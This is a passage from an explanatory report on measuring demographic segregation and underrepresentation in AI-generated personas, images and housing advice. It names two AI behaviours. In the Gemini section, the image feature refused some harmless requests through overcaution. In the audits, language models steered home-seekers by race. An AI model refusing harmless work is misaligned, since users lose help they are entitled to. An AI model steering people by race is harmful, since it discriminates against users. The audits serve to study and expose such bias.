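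The corrected index is 0 when outputs are as uneven as chance would make them, and negative when they are more even. If a developer made an image generator draw exactly five women in every ten pictures, the raw D would be 0 and the corrected index would be −0.33. An auditor could therefore treat a negative score as a possible sign of a hidden quota.

Another method, the bootstrap, estimates the bias from the sample itself. The auditor draws outputs at random from the original sample, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new sample is as large as the original. The auditor repeats this thousands of times and averages D across the new samples. The amount by which this average exceeds the original D is the estimated bias, which the auditor subtracts from the original D.

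The table compares the two corrections for the coin toss and the stereotyped model, with 10 outputs per occupation. The values are averages over many occupations, calculated before rounding.

| | Coin toss | Stereotyped model |
|---|---|---|
| True D | 0 | 0.60 |
| Measured D | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Distance from random allocation | 0 | 0.49 |
| Bootstrap correction | 0.14 | 0.58 |

Carrington and Troske's method correctly gives the coin toss a score of 0, but it subtracts too much from the stereotyped model's score if the aim is to estimate the true D. The bootstrap is accurate for the stereotyped model but removes less than half of the bias for the coin toss. Carrington and Troske's method is therefore better for an auditor who wants to know whether a model sorts people more than chance would. The bootstrap is better for estimating how strongly a model sorts people when the sorting is clearly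 not due to chance.

Nanni proposes a third approach, which groups occupations that may have the same underlying proportion of women and estimates one proportion for each group. Small differences within a group then don't count as segregation. As the sample grows, the data can support more groups, and the estimate approaches the ordinary D. In the simulations, this approach was generally more accurate than the bootstrap, especially in small samples. It also gives a range of uncertainty, which researchers seldom report for segregation indices, according to Nanni.

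An auditor could also use the correlation ratio, which is less affected by chance. Its expected value under random allocation is about 1/t, where t is the number of outputs per occupation, whatever the groups' sizes. That is 0.10 with 10 outputs per occupation and 0.01 with 100. Counting only a person's companions, as in the section on exposure, removes this bias. However, the correlation ratio measures something different from D, and it may be low even when a rare group is missing from half of the occupations.

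Whether to correct D for chance depends on what the score is for. Residents of an uneven city live with the unevenness whatever caused it, so the raw D describes their situation correctly. An auditor usually wants to know about a model's tendencies rather than the particular 200 personas it wrote, so the case for a correction is stronger. But if a company puts those 200 personas into a database, the raw D correctly describes the database.

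Unlike sociologists, who cannot add residents to a tract, auditors can also collect more outputs. With 1,000 personas per occupation, the coin toss gives a D of only about 0.025. Generating text is cheap, so this is often the simplest solution, but it is less practical when people have to label each picture by hand. The outputs should come from separate requests, as in the audit by van der Linden and colleagues, because the formulas assume that they are independent.

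## Fixed populations and known group membership

Suppose immigration doubles the Hispanic population of every neighbourhood in a city and nobody else moves. Hispanic residents are spread over the city as before, so D doesn't change, but their isolation rises because there are more of them in each neighbourhood. Sociologists consider this property, called composition invariance, a strength of D. A group's size depends on births, deaths and migration, while its distribution depends on rents, discrimination and preference. An index that mixed the two could show rising segregation even if landlords and neighbours behaved as before. *The Invariance Properties of the Mutual Information Index of Multigroup Segregation* (2009) describes the same argument for schools. Leaving size out of the index loses little information, because the census publishes it separately.

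Even in cities, the formula for the dissimilarity index (D) guarantees stability only if a group grows by the same factor in every neighbourhood, and real groups seldom do. In *When All Measures Fail the Same Way*, Barron, Hall and colleagues (2026) used simulations and US census data to test what happens when group proportions change but people sort themselves into neighbourhoods as before. D and the other common evenness indices all changed strongly. Barron and colleagues conclude that white–Hispanic segregation appears stable since 1990 only because the indices depend on group proportions.

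When a model invents people, it determines how many women there are as well as which jobs they have. A segregation index can reasonably ignore how few Black people live in a city, but an index that ignores how few appear in a model's outputs misses part of the disparity, because the model itself left them out. Composition invariance remains useful in most audits of treatment, where the auditor chooses how many women and men submit cases.

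### How a group can vanish without changing D

If a model makes 5 of every 100 personas women in each of the four occupations, D is 0, the best possible score, although women are nearly absent. The same problem can arise when a model does sort people by gender. If it writes the same number of men as in the original example but only a tenth as many women (9 nurses, 7 teachers, 3 doctors and 1 engineer), D stays the same and women's isolation falls. Isolation falls only because women make up a smaller share of each occupation, but in a city the same fall would be interpreted as integration.

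The last column of the table compares women's share of each occupation with their share in the imaginary workforce used earlier, where women make up 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent of the four occupations.

| | Women overall | D | Isolation | Average gap from the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 10 points |
| Women cut to a tenth | 9% | 0.60 | 0.29 | 32 points |
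| Five women in every 100 | 5% | 0 | 0.05 | 45 points |

The gap from the workforce is the only measure in the table that gets worse as women disappear. It is the two-group case of total variation distance, which Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, used to audit three image generators:

TVD = ½ Σ |p_g − q_g|

Here p_g is group g's share of the outputs for one prompt, and q_g is its share of the benchmark population. The arithmetic is the same as for D, but the sum runs over groups instead of occupations, so a missing group adds to the total. D is undefined for a group that never appears, because its formula would divide by zero.

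TVD needs a benchmark, and it can hide which group is underrepresented. Mucher and colleagues ran 150 prompts, each naming an occupation, a place or a surname, 100 times on each of three generators and compared the results with US census data. The average TVD was almost the same for Flux Schnell (0.310) and Imagen 4 Fast (0.312). But the classifier labelled only 172 of Imagen's pictures Black, about 1 per cent of its total and the fewest of the three. Auditors should publish each group's share alongside any single score.

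### Race in generated personas

In *Generating the Modal Worker*, the published version of their persona audit, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found near-absence on a large scale. On average across the four models and 41 occupations, the Black share of personas was 9 percentage points below the Black share of the US workforce, and the white share was 31 points below its workforce level. The Hispanic share was 17 points above its workforce level, and the Asian share was 12 points above.

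The gap of 9 points is large given that Black people were only 12.1 per cent of American workers in 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. If the 41 occupations resemble the workforce as a whole, the models left out about three in four of the Black workers that a representative sample would contain. Black personas were nearly absent from many occupations and appeared mostly in a few stereotyped ones, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's output.

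The 31-point gap for white workers is harder to interpret because the official categories overlap. Hispanic workers can be of any race, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational employment by race and ethnicity, 2011* (2012) counted 93 per cent of Hispanic people as white. The models could give a persona several labels but almost always gave one. Hispanic people were 17.6 per cent of workers in 2020, so a model that copied that workforce exactly but labelled each Hispanic worker only as Hispanic would appear to have about 16 points too few white workers. The same overlap would explain only half a point of the gap for Black workers.

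It also affects the finding on mixed-race personas. Fewer than 1 per cent of personas had more than one label, which van der Linden and colleagues describe as a near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity. They estimated the real share by adding up the four official percentages and counting everything above 100 as multiple identities, which gives about 33 per cent for cooks. They acknowledge in their appendix that most of these cooks would be Hispanic workers who also reported a race. The official tables don't show how many workers are, for example, both Black and white, so the true size of the gap is unknown.

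The most extreme stereotype was the housekeeper. The Hispanic share of housekeepers was about 48 percentage points above the real share in all four models, and Gemini made 99.9 per cent of its housekeepers Hispanic. Yet Gemini's average racial entropy within occupations was 1.26, close to the workforce's 1.32. Entropy measures how varied the workers are, so it can be close to the real figure even when the wrong groups are common.

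Averages over occupations can mislead too. By the preferred estimate of van der Linden and colleagues, three of the four models have slightly too few Asian workers in a typical occupation. The average surplus of 12 points comes from occupations such as biologist, where Mistral's Asian share was 87 points too high. (With the ordinary fitting method, only GPT-4 has too few.)

Van der Linden and colleagues' measure of exaggeration has a weakness like that of the isolation index. A value well below neutral normally means that a model has softened the differences between occupations. For Black workers, the value was that low because most occupations had hardly any Black workers, so the differences were small. The researchers recognise this and call it near-erasure.

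### Which population to compare with

Whether a group is underrepresented depends on the benchmark. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, surveyed the research on image generators and found two main benchmarks, equal shares and real-world statistics. They criticise automated audits for adopting equal shares without a good justification and note that most studies never specify how large a gap would be acceptable.

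In an example from Mucher and colleagues, a child asks an image generator for a lawyer six times and gets six white men. About 5 per cent of American lawyers are Black, so even a generator that matched the profession exactly would have a 74 per cent chance of drawing no Black lawyer in six attempts. That chance would be 18 per cent if the generator drew four racial groups in equal shares, and 5 per cent if it matched the child's own town and 40 per cent of the town's residents were Black.

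Equal shares don't carry past exclusion into new pictures, and they require no data. But they give a false impression of who does a job now, which matters to someone studying the profession. They also depend on the list of groups. With four racial groups, the target for each is 25 per cent. If an auditor adds a fifth category for everyone else, the target for Black lawyers drops to 20 per cent, although nothing about lawyers has changed.

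Labour statistics describe a real population and anyone can check them, so an auditor can use them to tell whether a model repeats an existing imbalance or enlarges it. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which only 8 of 43 generated occupations came within 5 per cent of the US workforce figures. One objection is that these figures reflect past discrimination, so matching them isn't obviously fair. They also cover only one country. Mucher and colleagues found that, of three generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 differed most from the US census, with an average TVD of 0.452, but they point out that its large share of Asian faces is closer to that of the world's population. A different benchmark might change the ranking.

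The third option is the user's own population. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) notes that research on search engines has not settled whether results for "CEO" should show equal numbers of women and men or reflect the chief executives where the user lives. Local figures could suit a school that wants pupils to recognise their own community. But the developer would have to know where each user is, and a user in Oslo may want a picture of a street in Lagos. Users in different places would also get different mixtures for the same prompt, so an auditor couldn't give the model a single score. Local figures also still reflect past discrimination if they describe local chief executives rather than local residents.

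Labour statistics are the best starting point for describing what a model does, because they show the direction and size of its departures from actual employment. Whether those departures are harmful is a separate question. Van der Linden and colleagues note, for example, that some people might see a surplus of women in high-status jobs as aspirational. An auditor can also publish the gap from equal shares for readers who prefer that target.

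### The Gemini images of 2024

In February 2024 Google let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people, then withdrew the feature about three weeks later. Gemini had drawn people of colour as Nazi soldiers and varied the race and gender of historical figures who were almost all white men. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, partly because its users live all over the world, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He added that the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. According to Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses had offended users and shown bias.

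Equal shares, today's workforce and the user's home town are all wrong benchmarks for a prompt about a German soldier in 1943, because the relevant population is the one the prompt describes. But Raghavan's examples of prompts that should produce a range of people, football players and someone walking a dog, don't describe any particular population. Auditors therefore have to choose a benchmark for each prompt rather than for each model, and an audit that mixes historical and present-day prompts needs more than one.

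The failure would have scored well on D. If a generator draws the same mixture of races for every prompt, including the soldiers of 1943, each group is spread evenly over the prompts and D is 0. Correct outputs would have a higher D because some groups belong in some historical scenes and not in others. An auditor could avoid this problem by measuring how far each prompt's outputs are from that prompt's own benchmark, or by leaving historical prompts out of D and checking their accuracy separately.

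The episode shows that an auditor who measures only variety can give a high score to outputs that nobody wanted. Google's error was to apply one rule to prompts that needed different ones, so the episode doesn't show that every attempt to vary the people in pictures is a mistake.

### Who assigns the groups

Most people report their own race in a census, but an auditor has to get the label for a generated person some other way. Van der Linden and colleagues had the models fill in a field for ethnicity, which avoids guessing but works only when a persona has such a field. For pictures, auditors use software or human annotators, and for stories they usually rely on names and pronouns.

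Classifiers can be very accurate at identifying race and gender when the faces are easy to classify. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three classifiers on 1,832 generated faces whose race and gender the prompt had specified. FairFace and CLIP identified race correctly 95 to 96 per cent of the time and gender more than 99 per cent of the time. DeepFace was correct 88 per cent of the time for race and 93 per cent for gender. However, when a prompt names a group, as in "three Black women", the generator may well draw typical or exaggerated features that make the faces easier to classify than those it draws when the prompt names no group.

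Other tests have found much larger errors, mostly for women. The table, from *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), shows how often three classifiers recognised the gender of people in images generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Classifier | Women recognised | Men recognised |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 96.8% | 98.9% |
| InsightFace | 80.9% | 87.5% |
| DeepFace | 51.1% | 99.6% |

The pictures in the table were generated from neutral prompts. When the prompt was for an "unhappy" Black woman, InsightFace classified only 9.5 per cent of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures as women, and 1 per cent of version 3.5's.

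These errors are large enough to produce an apparent bias by themselves. If a generator drew equal numbers of women and men, DeepFace would label 74 per cent of the pictures as men at the error rates in the table. *Newer Is Not Fairer*, which used DeepFace, reports 76.4 per cent men and argues that only an implausibly large error could explain the distance from 50 per cent. An error of that size is evidently possible. But one of its authors also checked 50 pictures by hand and disagreed with DeepFace on only two. If DeepFace had mislabelled half the women, the check should have found about eleven disagreements. Although the hand check was small, it supports the finding better than the argument from plausibility does.

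Race is harder to classify, especially for Hispanic people. Mucher and colleagues used a Gemini model as their classifier and compared its labels with those of two team members on 300 pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people agreed with each other at 0.786 and with Gemini at 0.715 on average. For the Hispanic category, agreement was only 0.463. Gemini tended to label as Hispanic some people whom the team saw as white, so the audit may overcount Hispanic people and undercount white people.

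Inferring group membership from names has similar problems. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, compared a popular tool's guesses with the self-reported genders of 19,924 scholars. The tool was wrong for 4.6 per cent of scholars overall, but for 43 per cent of Chinese women and, because it offers only two genders, for all 139 non-binary people.

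These error rates come from real people, who can report their own identity. A fictional character called Leslie has no gender beyond what the story implies, so representation is better judged by how readers or viewers would perceive the character. By that standard, annotators are sometimes right to disagree, because the picture is ambiguous. Anthis and colleagues note that many generated people don't clearly belong to any race. An auditor could record several viewers' labels and count such a person partly in each group they chose. For treatment, where real users may be involved, self-reported identity remains the right standard.

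Merging small groups to simplify the arithmetic also needs care. Wang (2025) points out in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that counting multiracial people with another racial group may be reasonable in some settings, but that non-binary people by definition don't belong with women or men.

### What labelling errors do to an index

Random labelling errors make groups look more evenly spread than they are. If a classifier mislabels one in ten women and one in ten men in the original four-occupation example, the women's shares appear to be 82, 66, 34 and 18 per cent instead of 90, 70, 30 and 10, and measured D falls from 0.60 to 0.48.

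The effect is much worse for a rare group. In the earlier example, where a minority makes up 2 per cent of 1,000 personas and all its members are in one of ten occupations, D is 0.92. With an error rate of 2 per cent in each direction, about half of the personas labelled as minority members belong to the majority. The minority appears to be almost twice its true size and present in every occupation, and D falls to 0.46. A classifier that is 98 per cent accurate could therefore hide both the segregation of a group and its near-absence.

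Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, found the same shrinkage with real people. In three studies, they tested ten tools that guess gender or race from names and compared the guesses with the truth. Their data included a sample of 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their race. In that sample, Black people were 53 percentage points more likely than white people to be registered Democrats. When the race tools assigned each voter to the most likely group, the measured gap was between 19 and 34 points.

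BIRDiE, a statistical method that uses probabilities instead of fixed labels, came within about one point of the true gap. It assumes that a person's name is unrelated to the outcome once race and location are known. This assumption is doubtful for generated personas, because a model may generate names that fit the occupation.

Discarding uncertain cases can introduce a different error. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters, and 89 per cent of those labels were correct. Because the voters it left out were disproportionately older Black people, the age gap between white and Black voters appeared 6 years larger than the true gap of 4.3 years. An image audit that drops faces of unclear gender could introduce the same kind of error if such faces are more common in some occupations than in others.

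Errors can also raise D if they depend on the occupation. Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, found that a common method of predicting ethnicity from surnames and neighbourhoods most often misclassifies minority members as white when they live in wealthy, educated areas. An image classifier might similarly treat a hard hat as a sign of a man and a nurse's uniform as a sign of a woman, and D would then partly measure the classifier's stereotypes. Cropping pictures to the face before classifying them would reduce this risk, as would checking the labels by hand for each occupation.

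### Measuring without group labels

Skin tone in pictures can be measured without assigning anyone to a race. Mucher and colleagues used software to find the skin in each picture and calculated its lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Among people the classifier labelled Black, average lightness was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for Flux and 50.1 for Imagen, a difference that a count of Black faces would not show. Stable Diffusion also had the most varied skin tones overall, although its racial mix was the furthest from the census.

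The correlation ratio can use skin lightness directly, while D needs cut-off points that divide it into groups. If each woman scores 1 and each man scores 0, the ratio is the share of the variation in scores that lies between occupations rather than within them. An auditor could calculate the same share for lightness. This proposed measure would show whether a generator gives darker skin to people in certain jobs. It would not detect a generator that drew everyone with light skin, so the auditor would also have to report average lightness. Lighting could also distort the result, since a model that puts office workers in bright rooms and miners in dark tunnels would seem to give them different skin tones.

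Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, go further and question whether to use racial categories at all. They argue that race is a status assigned by institutions and other people, and that segregation helps to maintain the categories. D is calculated using these categories as given, so using it reinforces them. But ignoring race would leave racial inequality unmeasured. At a minimum, they want every racial label in a dataset to carry a record of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. An audit could easily record whether the model itself, a classifier or an annotator assigned each label.

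Their more ambitious idea is to derive the categories from segregation itself:

1. List each person's features related to appearance, social class and national origin.
2. Add up the features of everyone in each census tract, and adjust for the tract's size.
3. Find the combination of features that varies most between tracts, using principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the main directions of variation in data.
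4. Score each person on that combination, and divide people into groups at some threshold.

The groups would reflect whatever separates people in that place, whether or not it matches an official category. Benthall and Haynes did not test the method, and they acknowledge that the groups might not correspond to anything people recognise as race.

An auditor could try the same steps with occupations in place of tracts, but generated pictures would make the results harder to interpret. Pictures of nurses and engineers probably differ most in clothing, such as uniforms and hard hats. Excluding clothing would help, but the auditor would then be deciding which features count as racial, which the method was supposed to avoid. D would also be high partly because the method looks for the most separated groups. To correct for this, the auditor could find the groups in one half of the outputs and calculate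 D in the other half.

A harder problem is that the method can find only groups that appear in the outputs. If a generator never draws dark-skinned people, skin tone will vary little between occupations, and the method will miss it. Labour statistics don't cover derived groups, so an auditor couldn't tell whether one was too small. The official categories are crude, but they let an auditor notice that Black workers are missing.

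## Residential choice and movement, with housing advice as the test case

The dissimilarity index (D) describes where people live, not how they came to live there. D between Black and white residents can be 0.60 whether households chose their neighbourhoods freely, took the only homes they could afford, or were turned away by landlords elsewhere. A common reading of that number, that 60 per cent of a group "would have to move", assumes that its members could live somewhere else and that an even mix is the right standard for the city. Whether anyone should object to a D of 0.60 also depends largely on its cause.

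### Preference, income and discrimination

Sociologists usually explain segregation by a mixture of preference, income and discrimination. Immigrants may want to live near people from the same country. A group with lower incomes can afford fewer neighbourhoods, so economic inequality would separate groups to some degree even if nobody discriminated. *Metropolitan racial residential segregation in the United States* (Crowell and Fossett, 2022) also points to institutional discrimination, exclusionary zoning, highway routes and disinvestment in segregated neighbourhoods.

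To compare these causes, they rewrote D as a difference between two groups' average neighbourhood outcomes, which let them trace the index back to individual households. Part of the difference arises because groups have different resources, such as income and education. Another part arises because households with the same resources live in different neighbourhoods depending on their group. In data from around 2010, the first part mattered more for Latino and Asian households than for Black ones. The second mattered for all three groups, and most in highly segregated cities. The second part is consistent with discrimination, but it could also include preference, since a household that can afford a mostly white neighbourhood may not want to live there.

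Paired tests give more direct evidence of discrimination. Two testers with similar finances and different races approach the same estate agent, and researchers compare what the agent offers them. Christensen and Timmins (2018) note in *Sorting or Steering* that such tests have revealed discrimination even though it is illegal.

Even mild preferences can separate groups, as the economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1969. In his model, agents of two types occupy a grid with some empty cells. An agent moves to a random empty cell if the share of its neighbours of its own type falls below a threshold.

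Suppose an agent moves when fewer than three in eight of its neighbours are of its own type. An agent with three neighbours of its own type and five of the other stays, although it is outnumbered. If one of the three leaves, only two of the agent's seven remaining neighbours, or 29 per cent, are of its type, so it leaves too. Its departure may push another agent of its type below the threshold. *Observing Micromotives and Macrobehavior of Large Language Models* (Cheng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports a run with this threshold and 180 agents of each type. Movement stopped after 16 rounds, by which time 77 per cent of the average agent's neighbours were of its own type.

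In another simulation, from *Eco3S* (2026), D rose from 0.29 to 0.74 while the agents' average satisfaction rose from 60 to 67. Schelling's model shows that mild preferences alone can segregate a city, but not that they caused the segregation in any particular city. A city where landlords refuse minority tenants could have the same D.

### People who choose nothing

Other people make the choices that produce a nurse in a model's output. The developer selects the training data and tunes the model, and somebody writes the prompt. Random sampling from the model's probabilities settles whatever the prompt leaves open. The nurse herself did not prefer nursing to engineering, and no employer turned her away. A user who requests "a female nurse" chooses the gender, but if the prompt is only "a nurse", the gender depends mostly on the developer's decisions and the training data.

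Personas can't move, so, as the section on evenness noted, the counterpart of "would have to move" is the share of outputs that someone would have to change. If the number of outputs per occupation is fixed, and the two groups make up shares P and Q of all outputs, that share is

2PQD

For the four occupations, where D is 0.60, the share of personas that would have to change occupation to even out the distribution is 0.30, or 120 of 400. For the minority that makes up 2 per cent of 1,000 personas and appears in only half of the occupations, D is 0.51 and the share is 0.02, or 20 personas. The first model would need far more correction, although the two values of D are similar.

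The share also depends on the target, which could be an even mix in every occupation. If the target is the imaginary workforce from the section on evenness, only 40 of the 400 personas would have to change.

A high dissimilarity index (D) also has different moral implications for generated personas than for city residents. In a city, preference is a partial defence of segregation, because forcing people to spread out would override their wishes. Personas have no wishes to override, so this defence doesn't apply to them. Nor does the main complaint about segregation, that it limits access to schools, jobs and healthcare, because personas need none of these.

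A high dissimilarity index (D) among generated people is therefore not a harm in itself. It matters if readers form beliefs from the pattern or a company uses the personas to make decisions about real people, and the auditor has to argue for that separately. The benchmark can also reproduce the causes of real segregation, because labour statistics reflect both career choices and discrimination, and D can't separate the two.

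### Language models in Schelling's setting

Simulated agents do move, so a language model can be used to decide whether an agent moves in Schelling's model. Cheng and colleagues tested five language models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They described an agent and its neighbours, then asked the language model to rate how likely the agent was to move and to stay. The groups were young and old, male and female, Black and white, libertarian and authoritarian, or theist and atheist. They used the average of ten ratings as the moving threshold on a grid of 360 agents.

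Cheng and colleagues conclude that a highly segregated society will emerge as more people follow such advice, however biased the model is. GPT-4o scored 90 per cent on a test of racial bias and GPT-3.5 scored 41 per cent, but segregation by race rose by almost the same amount with both.

"Highly segregated" overstates the result. The share of neighbouring pairs of the same type rose from 51 per cent to between 57 and 61 per cent for every combination of model and groups (calculated from the published scores). In the ordinary Schelling run, it reached 77 per cent.

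The prompt also told the models to consider only group membership, whereas someone deciding whether to move would normally mention rent or work. In a further test with GPT-4o, segregation increased when more than 40 per cent of agents followed the advice and the rest moved or stayed at random. Random moves break up clusters, so the 40 per cent figure probably depends on that assumption about the other agents.

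*SocioVerse2* (2026) used a language model to simulate household moves in a more realistic setting, the 781 census tracts of Chicago. The simulation started from the 2010 census, when D between Black and white residents was 0.835, and moved 15 per cent of households at random, which lowered D to 0.716. DeepSeek-V3 then decided whether each type of household would stay or move, and where. After 15 rounds, D had risen to 0.782 and the isolation index for Black residents from 0.658 to 0.700.

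The same simulation with conventional rules shows how little D reveals about causes:

| How households decide | D after 15 rounds |
|---|---|
| Language model | 0.782 |
| One threshold for everyone, random destination | 0.743 |
| One threshold for everyone, best available destination | 0.788 |
| A different threshold for each racial group | 0.875 |
| A weighted score for race, cost, schools, safety and other factors | 0.839 |

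All five produce a strongly segregated city. A researcher who knew only that D was 0.78 couldn't tell whether the households had followed the language model or the second of the two simple threshold rules.

Racial information drove the language model's decisions. In a part of the city with 218 tracts, D rose by 0.110 when the prompt included race and fell by 0.033 when it didn't. The researchers had given each type of household an ideal percentage of neighbours of its own race, so the model may mostly have applied preferences it was given, although *SocioVerse2* presents the households' differing preferences as arising without any hand-coded rule.

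### Audits of housing advice

When someone asks a chatbot where to live, they are choosing among actual neighbourhoods. One way the advice can go wrong is steering, which means directing clients towards or away from neighbourhoods because of race or another protected characteristic. In the United States, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits steering.

In the first audit, reported in *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (2024), Liu, So and colleagues sent 168,000 prompts to GPT-4 about renting and buying in the ten largest American cities where minorities together form the majority. The prompts varied the person's race, gender, sexuality, family status and source of income. The Star's *AI can perpetuate racist bias in real estate, study finds* (2024) quotes an example from an early stage of the work, in which a Black woman moving to New York with her family asks where to buy a house.

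Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 steered home-seekers by race, sending minority home-seekers to neighbourhoods with fewer opportunities. Advice to people who did not mention their race was most like the advice to white people. GPT-4 also steered Black and white people towards areas where their own group predominated, and did so most strongly in the more segregated cities.

Sources disagree about whether such advice is always wrong. *Navigating Fair Housing Guardrails in LLMs*, a guide from the American property site Zillow, counts it as possible steering if a model recommends mostly Latino neighbourhoods to someone who asks for a good area for Latino families. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) object to models taking a user's background into account without the user's wish or knowledge, but argue that some users want such advice.

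In an audit of seven models, users asked for neighbourhood recommendations in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some stated their race, some hinted at it through dialect or interests, and some gave no clue. The researchers then asked each model whether race had influenced its answer. For Black users of GPT-4o, the recommended neighbourhoods were on average 36 per cent Black when the model's answer was yes and 16 per cent when it was no. When users gave no clue to their race, the figure was 12 per cent. For white users, the white share was 39 per cent whether or not they gave a clue.

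### Seven models in four cities

*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the work of Liu and colleagues to seven models, all since superseded, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 2. It covered New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston. Each prompt cast the model as an estate agent advising a buyer who was Black, Hispanic, white or of unstated race, and asked for five ZIP codes (postal districts). The baseline prompt gave no other details. A second version added one of four sets of preferences, such as good schools and a safe, quiet area. A third kept these preferences and also instructed the model to infer the buyer's priorities first. Running every combination 20 times produced 20,160 data points.

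For each group, Samad and colleagues calculated a rank correlation between how often a model recommended a ZIP code and the group's share of that ZIP code's residents. A positive correlation means the model recommended ZIP codes more often when the buyer's own group made up a larger share of residents. The table shows the number of statistically significant correlations in their published results. Each cell covers 28 tests, one for each model in each city.

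| Buyer | Baseline | With preferences | With inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 towards own group, 0 away | 6 towards, 2 away | 5 towards, 0 away |
| Hispanic | 5 towards, 1 away | 1 towards, 5 away | 1 towards, 4 away |
| White | 6 towards, 0 away | 10 towards, 1 away | 10 towards, 0 away |

At baseline, 18 of the 84 correlations were significant, compared with about four expected by chance. Samad and colleagues correctly report that adding preferences typically increased the number of models that steered, but the number of significant correlations towards the buyer's own group stayed at 17. The whole increase came from correlations in the other direction, which rose from one to eight. Some of this increase may also reflect sample size, since there were four times as many answers with preferences as without.

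Results also varied by city. In Los Angeles, three models recommended ZIP codes with more Black residents to Black buyers at baseline, compared with one model in each of the other cities. In Houston, every significant correlation for Hispanic buyers was negative. Samad and colleagues suggest that gentrification there may have weakened the link between neighbourhoods and groups, but they did not test this. They conclude that results from one city can't be assumed to hold in another.

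The same preferences could also lead to different recommendations depending on the buyer's race. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude sent Black families who wanted good schools, safety and parks to mostly Black ZIP codes on the South Side, which often scored low on an index of income, employment and similar measures. They sent other families with the same preferences mostly to the more prosperous North Side. This comparison is stronger evidence of steering than a correlation for one group, because the buyers differ only in race.

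### What D and the isolation index would add

A correlation for one group does not show whether a model treats two groups differently. A hypothetical city has four ZIP codes, whose populations are 80, 60, 20 and 10 per cent Black and otherwise white. The table shows three ways a model might distribute its recommendations.

| | Same advice | Slight tilt | Complete separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to Black buyers (%) | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 28, 26, 24, 22 | 50, 50, 0, 0 |
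| Recommendations to white buyers (%) | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 22, 24, 26, 28 | 0, 0, 50, 50 |
| Correlation, Black buyers | −1 | +1 | undefined |
| Correlation, white buyers | +1 | +1 | undefined |
| D between Black and white buyers | 0 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Black share of areas recommended to Black buyers | 30% | 45% | 70% |
| Black share of areas recommended to white buyers | 30% | 40% | 15% |

In the first column, everyone gets the same advice, so D is 0, but the correlations suggest that the model sends white buyers towards white areas and Black buyers away from Black ones. Something like this may have happened in Houston, where, with inferred priorities, some models recommended whiter ZIP codes more often to Black and Hispanic buyers as well as white ones.

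Both correlations in the second column have their highest possible value even though the advice barely differs, because a rank correlation uses only the order of the ZIP codes. D measures how far apart the two distributions are.

The correlations in the third column are undefined if they cover only the ZIP codes that the model recommended to that group, because the model recommended each of those equally often. Samad and colleagues appear to have calculated their correlations from recommended ZIP codes only. They could not obtain a value for Gemini when its lists varied too little. Their highest correlation, 0.90 for Mistral's advice to Black buyers in Los Angeles, has a p-value that implies it covers only about eight ZIP codes. D includes the areas that a model never recommends to a group, which may be the most important areas when there is steering.

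The last two rows use a modified isolation index, with weights based on the buyers and each area's racial composition based on its existing residents. Kantharuban and colleagues' average share of the user's own race has the same form. Unlike D, the index reflects the racial mix of the recommended neighbourhoods. If two groups received entirely different ZIP codes with identical racial mixes, D would be 1 even though the model had not sorted anyone by the race of their neighbours. An auditor would want both D and the isolation index for every group, along with the isolation index for buyers of unstated race.

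To calculate the dissimilarity index (D), an auditor needs the number of times a model recommended each ZIP code to each group in response to otherwise identical prompts. For the isolation index, the auditor also needs census figures for each ZIP code's residents. Audits of this kind already collect both, but the tables Samad and colleagues published contain only the significant correlations.

The samples would have to be larger. At baseline, 20 answers with five ZIP codes each give 100 recommendations per group. If these cover ten ZIP codes, chance alone would produce a D of very roughly 0.18, even if both groups' recommendations came from the same distribution. The five ZIP codes in one answer also depend on each other, so an auditor who corrects for chance should shuffle whole answers between the groups, not single ZIP codes.

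### Ranking a fixed list of homes

The advice may depend less on race when the model only ranks homes that someone else has selected. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) gave three newer models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, lists of 120 real New York listings and the requirements of 150 invented renters. Each answer had to name five listings.

The models followed stated preferences. When one sentence in the request made rent, rather than commuting time, the top priority, the median recommended rent fell by $646 a month and the commute lengthened by about 12 minutes. These figures are for the cheapest of the three models, and the Anthropic model responded similarly. The advice was still poor, since the recommended rents were $606 above those of the five cheapest suitable listings.

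Changing the renter's name from one Americans tend to associate with white people to one they associate with Black people had almost no effect. Mentioning a housing voucher had no effect either, with one small exception that favoured the renter. Lo also made 105 comparisons of the recommended homes' neighbourhoods, including their income and racial composition, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests.

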